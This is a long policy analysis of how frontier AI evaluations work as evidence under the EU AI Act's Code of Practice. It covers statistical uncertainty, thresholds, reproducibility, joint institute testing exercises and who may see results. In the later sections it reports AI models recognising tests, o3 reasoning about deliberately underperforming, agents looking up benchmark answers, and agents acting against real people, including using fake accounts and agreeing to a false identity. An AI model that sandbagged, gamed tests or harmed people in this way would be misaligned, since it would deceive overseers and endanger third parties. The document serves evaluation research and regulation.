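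The opposite rule, under which a model reaches the tier only if the whole interval is above 20%, gives providers a reason to run small tests. If a provider ran only 20 tasks, its model could solve seven of them (35%) and still avoid the tier. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses decision theory to set the standard of evidence, weighing how bad each possible mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is nine times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the provider should add them once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%.

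Evaluators can easily compare a score with a threshold and ignore the uncertainty in the score. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an example organisation approves a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. The example gives no uncertainty interval for the score. The problem is familiar in manufacturing quality control, where a rule of this kind has about a 50% chance of accepting a process that lies exactly on the limit, according to *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026).

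Suppose a second team improves the prompts and tools, and the model solves 40 of the same 200 tasks. The score rises five points to 20%, where the tier starts. Neither of the original intervals allowed for this, because both describe only the uncertainty from sampling tasks under one set-up. If the first team had run 2,000 tasks and again scored 15%, its Wilson interval would have narrowed to 13.5% to 16.6%, but it would still have described only the model's performance with the weaker prompts and tools.

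The Code's safety margin has to cover this gap. It must take account of weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the test, safeguards that attackers may get around, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Past accuracy offers a practical way to set the margin. If better elicitation raised the scores of a provider's last four models by three to eight points within six months, a margin of one point would be hard to defend. But the Code doesn't set a minimum margin, so two providers with the same model and score could reach different decisions.

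Research institutes and the AI Office could share every calculation in this example. The Office would still need a decision rule, which UK AISI does not need when it reports 15% and the interval.

### Scores that reduce a provider's duties

Appendix 2 of the Code sets the terms of the exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The provider of an exempt model doesn't need to use independent external evaluators before release or update the Model Report every six months, and it faces looser rules on outside access and published summaries.

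A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Any other reference model must have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. In both cases, the provider must know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the model later loses its reference status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessment it had skipped.

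The new model must score no higher than the reference model, and it must not create any materially different way of causing harm that the provider can reasonably foresee. The Code lets the provider disregard small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.

The condition about scores is difficult to apply and needs some tolerance. If the provider compares equally capable old and new models on ten independent benchmarks, the new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each one, ignoring ties. It would score no higher than the old model on all ten in only about 1 in 1,000 such comparisons.

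Too much tolerance could let a careless provider call a new model equal to an older one when it is actually better. If each model takes a separate sample of 200 tasks and solves about 15%, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about seven points, so a five-point improvement might not be statistically significant. The proper method is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The provider would have to show that any increase is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of two points, it would need roughly 3,900 tasks per model for an 80% chance of passing, though fewer if both models took the same tasks.

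A small sample usually makes a researcher miss a finding, but in a compliance evaluation it could get the provider an exemption. To guard against this, the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, but the provider sets that margin too.

### What a threshold stands for

To justify starting the tier in the example at 20%, the provider needs the risk model that the Code requires. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a risk model traces the steps that lead to a harm and estimates how likely and how serious that harm is.

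*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. If an attack has several steps, P is the product of each step's chance of success. In an invented example, an attacker has an 80% chance of finding a way in, a 15% chance of exploiting the flaw behind it, and a 50% chance of stealing the data, so the attack succeeds 6% of the time. With 1,000 attempts a year and €1 million of harm per success, the expected harm is €60 million a year.

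If better elicitation raises the middle step to 20%, the expected harm is €80 million. But if the same attackers would have succeeded 5% of the time without AI, they would have caused €50 million of harm anyway. The middle step's five-point rise, which neither interval covered, therefore triples the harm due to the model, from €10 million to €30 million.

A common risk model could also make companies' thresholds comparable. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depended on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depended on what the model could do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for hacking. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company could exceed.

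Their own figures show how far off this is. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their success rates and attack volumes as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. A provider could measure its 15% precisely and still not know within a factor of ten how much harm it represents. The Code makes some allowance for this uncertainty by letting providers express the final risk estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

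Some harms are also too rare for an ordinary test. Kaur compares two possibilities: that a model produces harmful output at a rate p, or at half that rate. If n prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

At a rate of 1%, 458 clean answers cut those odds to a tenth, but at 0.1%, 520 clean answers cut them by less than a quarter. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the rate falls below about one in 72,000.

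Skilled attackers may provide better evidence than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign succeeds 90% of the time when a model is unsafe and 10% of the time when it is acceptably safe. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. These percentages are hypothetical, and a high success rate alone proves little because the campaign might break safe models just as often. But if a regulator simply demanded larger samples to test for rare, catastrophic harms, the provider would spend a lot of money and the regulator would learn very little.

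### Who decides what is state of the art

The AI Act requires protocols that are both "standardised" and "state of the art". The Code avoids fixing methods that would soon be out of date, but interface, a European policy think tank, points out that vague rules leave companies unsure what counts as compliance. Somebody therefore has to decide what the state of the art is.

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that providers alone can't determine the state of the art, because the Code's standard goes beyond what they accept as best practice. Independent experts, academics and civil society should also help establish it. To qualify, a method would have to be technically feasible, proportionate to the risk and open to independent checking.

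Raising the token limit seems to meet all three conditions, at least for hacking tests: providers can do it easily, the cost is modest, and UK AISI and Irregular found the effect on separate sets of tasks.

Under their proposal, anyone could submit evidence for a new method, and the AI Office would assess it with help from the Scientific Panel. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which summarises the memo, also recommends a register of current methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. If the register recorded the date each method was added, an official could check which methods a competent provider should have known about on the day of a test.

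The register could lag behind the research, though. Peer review may take longer than a method stays useful, and the Office has few people to spare. Providers might also wait for an official entry before adopting a better method they already know about. But the Code still requires a signatory to update its Model Report if better evaluation methods suggest that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate. In theory, this gives outside researchers considerable influence. *A call for better risk modelling* encourages them to publish risk models on the grounds that a better one could become something companies have to use.

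RAND's suggestions are a less formal attempt to define good work. They cover an evaluation's design, implementation, execution and documentation, and are meant for providers, outside testers, policymakers and academics. One set of advice can evidently be useful to both regulators and researchers. But RAND calls its suggestions preliminary, and an official can't use them to determine whether a provider that ignored one broke the law.

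The conflict in the Act looks easier to manage if "standardised" applies to the parts of an evaluation that go out of date slowly. The methods for calculating an interval, recording settings and deciding unclear cases could stay the same for years, while tasks and elicitation techniques could change every few months.

### Checklist or floor

Critics of legal standards worry that companies will do what the text lists and no more. Companies could treat the Code's "at least 20 business days" as exactly 20 for every test, including those that need 60. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED), similarly warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. METR (2025) published a template for the safety frameworks that the Code requires, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, including a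 section on rigorous evaluations. METR cautions that the template doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a good framework, but a company in a hurry could copy the wording and change little about its testing.

A legal minimum helps most with the companies that do least. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already published. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies, though a passage in a policy document doesn't prove that a company does what it describes. A legal duty makes it harder for those companies to drop the measures under pressure from a competitor, and it extends them to companies that never promised anything.

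Neither side has much data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence that risk management practices work in the real world as limited. The argument for a floor seems stronger for time, staff, access and elicitation, because more effort there usually produces a better test and an official can see whether the provider made that effort. The worry about checklists is more serious for external validity, because a provider can document every difference between its test and the real world without removing any of them. The Office could reduce that risk by asking how each difference might have changed the score and how much of the safety margin the provider had set aside for that difference.

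## Whether a test must give the same result again

A provider that disputes a compliance finding will probably start by rerunning the test. If the AI Office reports that a model solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks and the provider's engineers get 48 with the same files, the Office has to explain the difference or withdraw the figure. The same gap would embarrass UK AISI, but it could publish a correction and continue its work.

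Repeatable tests also help a regulator treat providers equally. The imaginary model averages 62 successes, with 20 tasks that can go either way. If a rule required extra safeguards at 60 or more, the model would score below 60 by chance in about one run in eight and avoid them. Two providers with equally capable models would get different findings more than one time in five. Averaging ten runs would cut the chance of such a low score to well under 1%, so this unfairness is fairly easy to fix.

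Two runs of that model can easily differ by six successes, and a lawyer could present the difference as a contradiction unless somebody had set a tolerance beforehand. But if the scoring follows a fixed rule, anyone who recalculates the score from the saved logs should get exactly 62, and a regulator can reasonably insist on that.

### What the Code accepts as evidence

The European Commission's Code gives several examples of how a provider can show that an evaluation is reproducible. Independent third parties can repeat it, or experts can review it. The provider can securely give the AI Office enough of the test data and code, with descriptions of the method, the computing environment and the elicitation. The provider can also use public interfaces, technical standards and publicly available tools.

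These examples differ a lot in strength as evidence. If an outside team reruns the test and gets a consistent score, that is direct evidence that the result can be reproduced. A provider's use of a public tool only makes a rerun easier, and a peer reviewer can approve an evaluation without running anything.

Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Commission has about that long to impose a fine. The Code lists documents about the model that must be kept, but not the model itself. An official investigating an old case could read how the provider got 62 but might have no model left to test. Anyone can save a copy of a model if its weights are public, but otherwise only the provider can. Storing the weights for ten years would cost a large company very little, though it would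 also have to protect them from theft throughout.

### Why exploration is hard to repeat

Someone exploring a model changes the protocol as they learn more about the model. A tester who notices that an agent has guessed who runs the test, as UK AISI did, might give it a new tool to see what else it can work out. A second tester with the same notes might choose differently, or the agent might not make the guess. A tester who had promised to follow a script could not have followed up the guess. Network members agree only that evaluations should be repeatable "in principle", according to UK AISI.

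A discovery can be reproducible even when the search that led to it isn't. Once a tester has logged how an agent attacked an outside system, someone else can build a fixed test of that behaviour. UK AISI did roughly this after its own incident, and could then compare several OpenAI models. Dubois and colleagues make a similar distinction in log analysis, between exploring existing logs and creating new ones to answer a specific question.

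The AI Office could therefore handle the open-ended testing that the Code requires by asking an outside team to reproduce what the provider's testers found, without having to retrace their search. But this doesn't work well when the provider reports finding nothing. If a second team also finds nothing, both may have missed the same thing, and if it does find something, it may have been luckier.

### What changes a score when the test stays the same

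The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the word it rates most likely. Even then, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, its answers can vary, partly because the computers running the model process several requests together and the grouping can affect the output. The effect is usually tiny, but in a long hacking task, a different command in the first minute can change what the agent does for the next hour.

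The hosting company's choices also affect a model's score. The company may limit how much text the model can take in at once, or store the weights with less numerical precision to save memory. The Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities at different hosts. Two institutes could therefore correctly name the same model in their reports but have tested configurations that perform differently.

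Providers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. An updated model can score lower than the old one even if it is better. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites evidence that the extra training that companies give their models can make them work less well with open-source agent software. If an institute reran last year's test with last year's software, it might wrongly conclude that the new version was weaker.

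A language model used as a grader may also pass an answer one day and fail the same answer the next. A fixed scoring rule avoids this but can be consistently wrong. The same paper describes two scoring faults that made models look 16% and 17% weaker than they were. Rerunning those tests with the same code would have reproduced the faults.

### How far the institutes have agreed

The Network has measured some of these effects in joint exercises. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public. They used well-known benchmarks that were already too easy to distinguish good models, because they wanted to compare their methods and not learn about Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

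| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score, which gives partial credit) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five points until they shared their code and read the transcripts together. The causes were the token limit and the way the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, details that a press release would normally leave out.

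The larger gap on the reading test was deliberate. The US team wrote detailed instructions and let the model reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The UK and US teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, yet their scores were more than nine points apart. A reader who saw only one of these results would have greatly overestimated its precision.

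For the next exercise, in February 2025, the institutes agreed on all the prompts for the hacking tests before starting. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this saved time afterwards. The main part of the exercise tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. Singapore ran the English questions three times and the Japanese ones twice, found the results consistent enough, and based the reported figures on a single run.

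Grading was the bigger problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the automated grader's verdicts with people's. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave harmful information after a warning, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. A grader that consistently makes this mistake will produce results that are repeatable but wrong. Human annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

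#### The July 2025 exercise

The third exercise, on AI agents, is the most relevant to enforcement because the AI Office helped to run it. The AI Office carried out the hacking tests with UK AISI and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The US did not take part, although the teams used CAISI's version of the Cybench tasks.

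The three teams tested two open models, called Model E and Model F in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They used the 40 Cybench tasks and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. Every team started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then changed one setting at a time, such as the temperature, the prompt, the token limit or the tools, to see its effect.

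The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no statistically significant effect. Prompts may still matter, since both models' Intercode scores fell by up to about six points with the new prompts, and the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead, which used many more tokens.

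Temperature clearly affected only one model. At the highest setting, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode as at the lowest, and its average score was 39% lower. Model F hardly changed, probably because other settings already limited how unusual its choices could be. So two models at the same temperature were not really tested under the same conditions. Seah and colleagues recommend finding good settings for each model before the main test. A regulator that wants to treat providers equally should therefore give each model the same amount of tuning, even if the models end up with different settings.

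The report's list of key findings reverses this result, naming Model F as the one that declined. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the mistake. The mistake is small, but an official who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, and could discover this only by checking the detailed results.

In the logs, success on a single attempt also depended partly on luck. Model E had mixed results on 49% of the Intercode tasks, succeeding in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. For Model F, the share was 57%. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but hardly changed between five and ten.

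Some failures were repeatable but had little to do with the models. Both agents failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts, probably because the test machine couldn't download a file that an ordinary browser could. The instructions for another task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A stronger model might have worked around many of these faults, but an official who only reran the test would have got the same low score and had more confidence in it.

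The exercise provides less evidence on how closely the three teams agreed, because Seah and colleagues break the main results down by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. The clearest evidence on agreement is still the 2024 exercise, in which teams with similar plans got different scores on easy questions and could reconcile them once they had each other's code.

Singapore led the other half of the July exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and according to UK AISI they disagreed with human annotators on an average of about 23% and 28% of the tasks. One grader recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had begun a harmful task. Annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent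 should send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers later tests by South Korea and Singapore of leaks in everyday settings such as customer service.

With that much disagreement, a legal finding about an agent's behaviour would be hard to defend if it rested only on an automated grade. The AI Office would need people to check a good share of the transcripts, with written rules for borderline cases. It is much easier to defend the result of a hacking test in which the agent either finds the secret string or doesn't.

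### Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score

Testers can experiment freely and still report a score that others can check, as long as they don't experiment on the tasks behind that score. According to the Network, using the same tasks for both is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It inflates scores even when nobody cheats. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the imaginary model, none of which makes any real difference. The average score is 62, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 66 by luck, and the tester will naturally want to report that one.

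The Network's split into exploratory, tuning and final tasks avoids this. An institute with 200 hacking tasks might use 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final test. It can try odd ideas on the first 5 and change the protocol every day while it works on the 145, but it doesn't look at the last 50 until the protocol is settled.

If the model solves 8 of the 50 final tasks (16%), the simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 26%. If it solved 30 of 200, the interval would be about half as wide, from about 10% to 20%.

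The loss of precision could decide the outcome for the provider whose systemic risk tier starts at 20%. Under the two-sided Wilson interval, its model would score clearly below the tier only if it solved no more than 4 of the 50 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 15% would score clearly below the tier only about one time in nine on 50 tasks, compared with four in ten on 200.

The provider could use a smaller tuning set. With a split of 5, 45 and 150 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, but 45 tasks may be too few to tell a good prompt from a mediocre one. Running each of the 50 final tasks ten times has limited benefit, because it removes the luck of a single attempt but not of which tasks were chosen. The best solution is to write more tasks, which is slow and expensive.

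The final set also loses its value once the tester has learned from it. If the tester sees a score of 16%, improves the prompt and runs the same 50 tasks again, those tasks have become tuning tasks. Broken tasks cause a similar problem. A task with a misnamed file shouldn't count, but a tester who decides which tasks are broken after seeing the score can push the result up or down. It would be safer to write the rule for excluding tasks in advance and have someone who hasn't seen the score apply it.

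### Whether providers should know the test in advance

Providers have good reasons to want to see a test early, since they can then check that it works with their model and make sure the right staff are available. It also seems unfair to judge a company by a test it learns about only after releasing the model. In the EU, providers choose and run most of their own tests, so this conflict mostly comes up when the AI Office or an independent external evaluator does the testing.

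Once a test is known, it may stop measuring what it used to measure. A developer can train a model on published answers by accident, or on similar tasks deliberately. The deliberate training may raise the score much more than it improves the model's real skill. The Network warns that familiarity with a test's format can be enough to raise the score. DeepSeek V4 had excellent results in mathematics and weaker ones on CAISI's private programming test, which fits this pattern, although the model may simply be better at mathematics.

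Agents can also look up answers during a test, as CAISI found on Cybench. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes web-browsing agents that found the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face.

The European Commission's Code gives some protection. It lists respecting canary strings as an example of good practice. These are unique markers that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and keep them out of the training data. This works only if the developer looks for the marker and everyone who copies the test copies the marker too. The Code also forbids providers from storing or analysing independent external evaluators' inputs to a model, or the model's outputs, without the evaluators' permission.

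#### Models that recognise a test

Secrecy doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It then described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. In English alone, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases of this kind for one model and five for the other. They attributed much of this to unrealistic tools, such as a simulated search tool that didn't support the commands people normally use on the real site.

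Other evidence from 2025 is more worrying. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that in one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get some wrong on purpose. In another case, it considered underperforming and then answered honestly. Its score in the second case would look the same as that of a model that had never considered underperforming.

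By July 2026, the Network was treating models' ability to recognise tests as a common problem that testers should expect. It advises testers to report whenever a model mentions that it is being tested, and cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody yet has a good way to measure this unmentioned recognition. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider can't treat it as only a testing problem.

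Repeating a test does not guard against a model that recognises it, because the model could recognise it every time and get the same misleading score in Brussels, London and Singapore.

### Three remedies

One compromise is to publish the method and keep the tasks private. The provider would know that the test had 100 hacking tasks with certain tools, a limit of 50 million tokens and a published scoring rule, and it could practise on a few sample tasks. This gives the provider most of the notice it can fairly ask for. But the provider can't reproduce the score without the tasks, and if the AI Office hands them over in a dispute, the Office can't safely use them to test that provider again. The provider can also train its model on tasks in the same format.

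Another remedy is preregistration, in which the tester files a plan before the test. The plan lists the tasks, the number of attempts, the reasons for leaving a task out and how the result will be calculated. After their scores diverged in 2024, the three institutes discussed preregistration and how to report negative results. Preregistration would help the AI Office answer the obvious objection that officials kept adjusting the test until the model scored 81. The Office could keep the tasks secret and still give the provider a cryptographic hash of them, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. A court could later use the hash to check that the tasks had not changed.

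Preregistration needn't hinder research, because a tester can depart from the plan and say so. The more serious risk is committing to a mistake by writing the plan too early. Singapore's team could have preregistered the settings that lowered its first mathematics score, and the score would still have been wrong despite the proper documentation. The best time to file the plan is probably after tuning and before anyone runs the final tasks.

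The institutes could also use new tasks each time, which would limit the damage when a set leaks but make scores harder to compare. Even if two random sets of 100 tasks were equally difficult on average, the same model's scores on them could differ by about 13 points by chance, compared with six if it took the same set twice. If the new tasks were harder, the difference could be larger. Keeping some old tasks in every new set would let the institutes estimate how much harder the new ones were, using the kind of statistical model that CAISI borrowed from school exams, but the old tasks are the most likely to have leaked. Replacing the tasks each time would be affordable for short puzzles but very expensive for simulated networks.

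For compliance tests, private tasks and a preregistered plan look like the best combination, with tasks rotated where new ones are easy to produce. None of this stops a model from recognising a test. Testers can make the tools more realistic, remove the most obvious clues and run the same tasks again. If the model behaves differently, the earlier score was unreliable. If it behaves the same, either the clues didn't matter or the model recognised both versions.

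## Who may see the methods and results

Even a private test has several groups of readers. The AI Office needs enough detail to judge a provider's work, and a provider that faces a fine needs enough to contest the result. Other evaluators need the set-up to reproduce it, and the public would like to know whether to believe the conclusion. If everyone got everything, the tasks would end up in training data and anyone planning an attack would get a tested method. At present, each group gets roughly this:

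| Audience | Compliance evaluation in the EU | Research evaluation in the UK and US |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or government | The full Model Report, and more on request | What the institute passes on, from what the developer agreed to show it |
| Provider of the tested model | Nothing from the Commission's file before the preliminary findings; then edited documents for the company and full ones for named outsiders | Often the findings, sometimes the transcripts |
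| Other evaluators | The public summary, unless the provider or the Commission brings them in | Published methods and tools, and more inside the Network |
| Public | A summary with removals, where the Code requires one | Posts and papers from UK AISI, much less from CAISI since the summer of 2026 |

### What the AI Office gets to read

Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's Code, a Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The provider must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human performance where applicable. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. A provider can black out a passage only if a national security law requires it. The Office also learns closely guarded information, such as the techniques a provider plans to use on the model over the next six months.

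For each relevant evaluation, the provider adds at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Five is not many. In the imaginary hacking test, the model used a leaked string in eight of the 100 tasks. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one of those eight is

1 − (92 × 91 × 90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.35

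So the Office would miss the fault about two times out of three. It would need 31 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching it. The Office can ask for a larger sample under the Code, and probably should whenever a score is close to a systemic risk tier. Because the provider draws the sample, officials also have to trust that it is random, unless they choose the transcript numbers themselves.

Random samples often miss rare events, so the Code also requires any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. A transcript in which an agent worked out who was testing it would presumably qualify, but the provider decides whether it does.

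If outside testers took part, they can tell the Office directly how much time and access they had. This is useful because a provider that gave its testers only three days has little reason to emphasize that.

No one is required to give UK AISI or CAISI a document like the Model Report, and an EU official who wants UK AISI's unpublished transcripts can request them but cannot compel UK AISI to share them.

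### Secret tasks in a dispute

Suppose the Office writes 100 hacking tasks that no provider has seen, a model solves 81 of them, and the Commission relies on that score in its preliminary findings. Article 8 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 then gives the provider itself every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider hires and names in advance, can normally read the whole file without redactions.

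These outsiders must accept terms of disclosure, and the Commission can require them to read the material on its premises. They can't be employees of the provider. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told promptly.

The regulation doesn't mention test tasks. The Commission could treat them as internal documents, which Article 8 excludes from the right of access, or black them out as confidential in the provider's copy. In exceptional cases it may keep a document from the outside experts, but only to protect whoever submitted it. That exception fits tasks borrowed from another institute better than tasks the Office wrote itself. A court might reject all of these arguments if the score were the main evidence, because the provider has a right to be heard and can't say much about a score of 81 on tasks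 that nobody on its side has read.

The best option seems to be for the Office to save every transcript and let only the outside experts read them. The experts could spot leaked strings about as easily as the company's own staff, and the people who train the next model would never see the tasks. If the experts reran the tasks instead, they would have to send them to the model, which normally runs on the provider's computers, where the provider could log them. The Commission can make a provider switch off logs of the Commission's own sessions, but the regulation has no such rule for experts whom the provider has hired.

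The provider is still at a disadvantage, because the experts can't discuss the tasks with its engineers. An engineer who built the model might notice at once that the Office had tested it with a setting no customer can switch on, which an outsider could easily miss. Within a week of getting access, the experts can ask for an edited version to show the company, or for permission to bring in another named person. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the provider couldn't otherwise defend itself properly.

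After the case, the tasks are less useful even if everyone has followed the rules. The provider may use documents from the file only in those proceedings and related ones under the AI Act, so it may not train a model on them. But a breach would be hard to prove, since a better score the next year could have many causes. The Office could write 300 tasks, test the model on 100 and keep 200 in reserve. It would have to pick the 100 at random before testing, or the provider would reasonably suspect officials of picking the tasks on which the model looked most dangerous.

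The Office might also want to cite a competitor's better method to show that a provider's elicitation was below the state of the art. Article 9 lets the Commission ask the competitor to mark its secrets, justify each one and supply an edited version with a short description of every removal. If the competitor doesn't answer, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. A company that reports its methods fully to the Commission therefore runs some risk that a rival's experts will read them.

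Research institutes can be less formal with developers. In August 2026 UK AISI published a report on its hacking test of Mythos 5, in which agents acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October Anthropic published its own analysis of those nine transcripts, alongside an independent report. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two sides agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have had better training or might have noticed the test, and readers could weigh both explanations. In an EU case, the provider would put its explanation in written observations to the Commission, which the public might never see.

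### Outside testers who want to publish

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires a provider to let independent external evaluators study a model after its release, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The provider must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, where it exists. The provider chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

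A signatory must not take legal or technical action against these evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, in retaliation for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, deliberately access confidential user data in breach of EU law, put public safety at significant risk, or use their findings as a threat. An evaluator who accidentally comes across user data must collect only what is necessary, keep it private and delete it as soon as the law allows.

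Evaluators must also follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure can't let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days from the day it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code doesn't say who decides whether it is. The provider will probably claim the exception first, and the evaluator will have to choose between waiting and losing the protection.

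A six-week delay in publication is reasonable when the provider needs time to repair a weakness that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the provider's own tests were poor. If an evaluator gets 81 successes where the provider reported 62, publishing the two scores does not help attackers, and the delay mainly protects the provider from embarrassment.

The protection also has gaps. It binds only companies that have signed the chapter, and it covers testing after release. Outsiders who evaluate a model before release must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Model Report includes their reports only as far as confidentiality allows, though they keep control over publishing their findings. A company can also stop working with a critic without anyone being able to prove retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving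 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

Government institutes share more with each other. After their scores diverged in 2024, the British, American and Singaporean teams could exchange code and read the transcripts together. ISED suggests something similar for methods of getting around a model's safeguards. An evaluator could send them through a secure channel to the developer or to members of the Network, and leave them out of anything it publishes. A private tester without such a channel has to work from the public description, so it can't be sure of repeating the original test.

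### What reaches the public

The public has the weakest claim to see methods and results under the European Commission's Code. Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The provider may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

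Under these terms, one provider could publish 200 pages of results and another a few paragraphs, and both might comply. The public has no right to the five samples, and the measure doesn't require a provider to mark where it has removed something or explain why. A researcher reading a short summary can't tell whether the provider ran a weak test or left out the details of a good one.

ISED, by contrast, argues in its post for the Network that evaluators should be as open as possible by default, because nobody can trust, compare or use results whose origin they can't examine. Openness also helps other researchers find mistakes. At a minimum, evaluators should explain what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

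ISED would withhold dangerous content (such as questions about making weapons), adversarial methods that would help an attacker, and test sets that developers might train on. Even then, evaluators should describe how they built and checked the tasks, and perhaps publish a few invented examples. ISED would also give the public the least detail, give trusted bodies such as governments more, and perhaps give developers the full findings about weaknesses in their models.

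Releasing only some of the tasks also lets evaluators check whether a model has trained on the public ones. Suppose a model solves 80% of 300 public tasks but only 62% of 100 equally difficult private ones. The 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 private tasks, the margin would be about 22 points and the same gap would be weak evidence. ISED gives another reason for withholding a large share, which is that developers can use released tasks to generate similar ones for training, but it doesn't specify how large the share should be.

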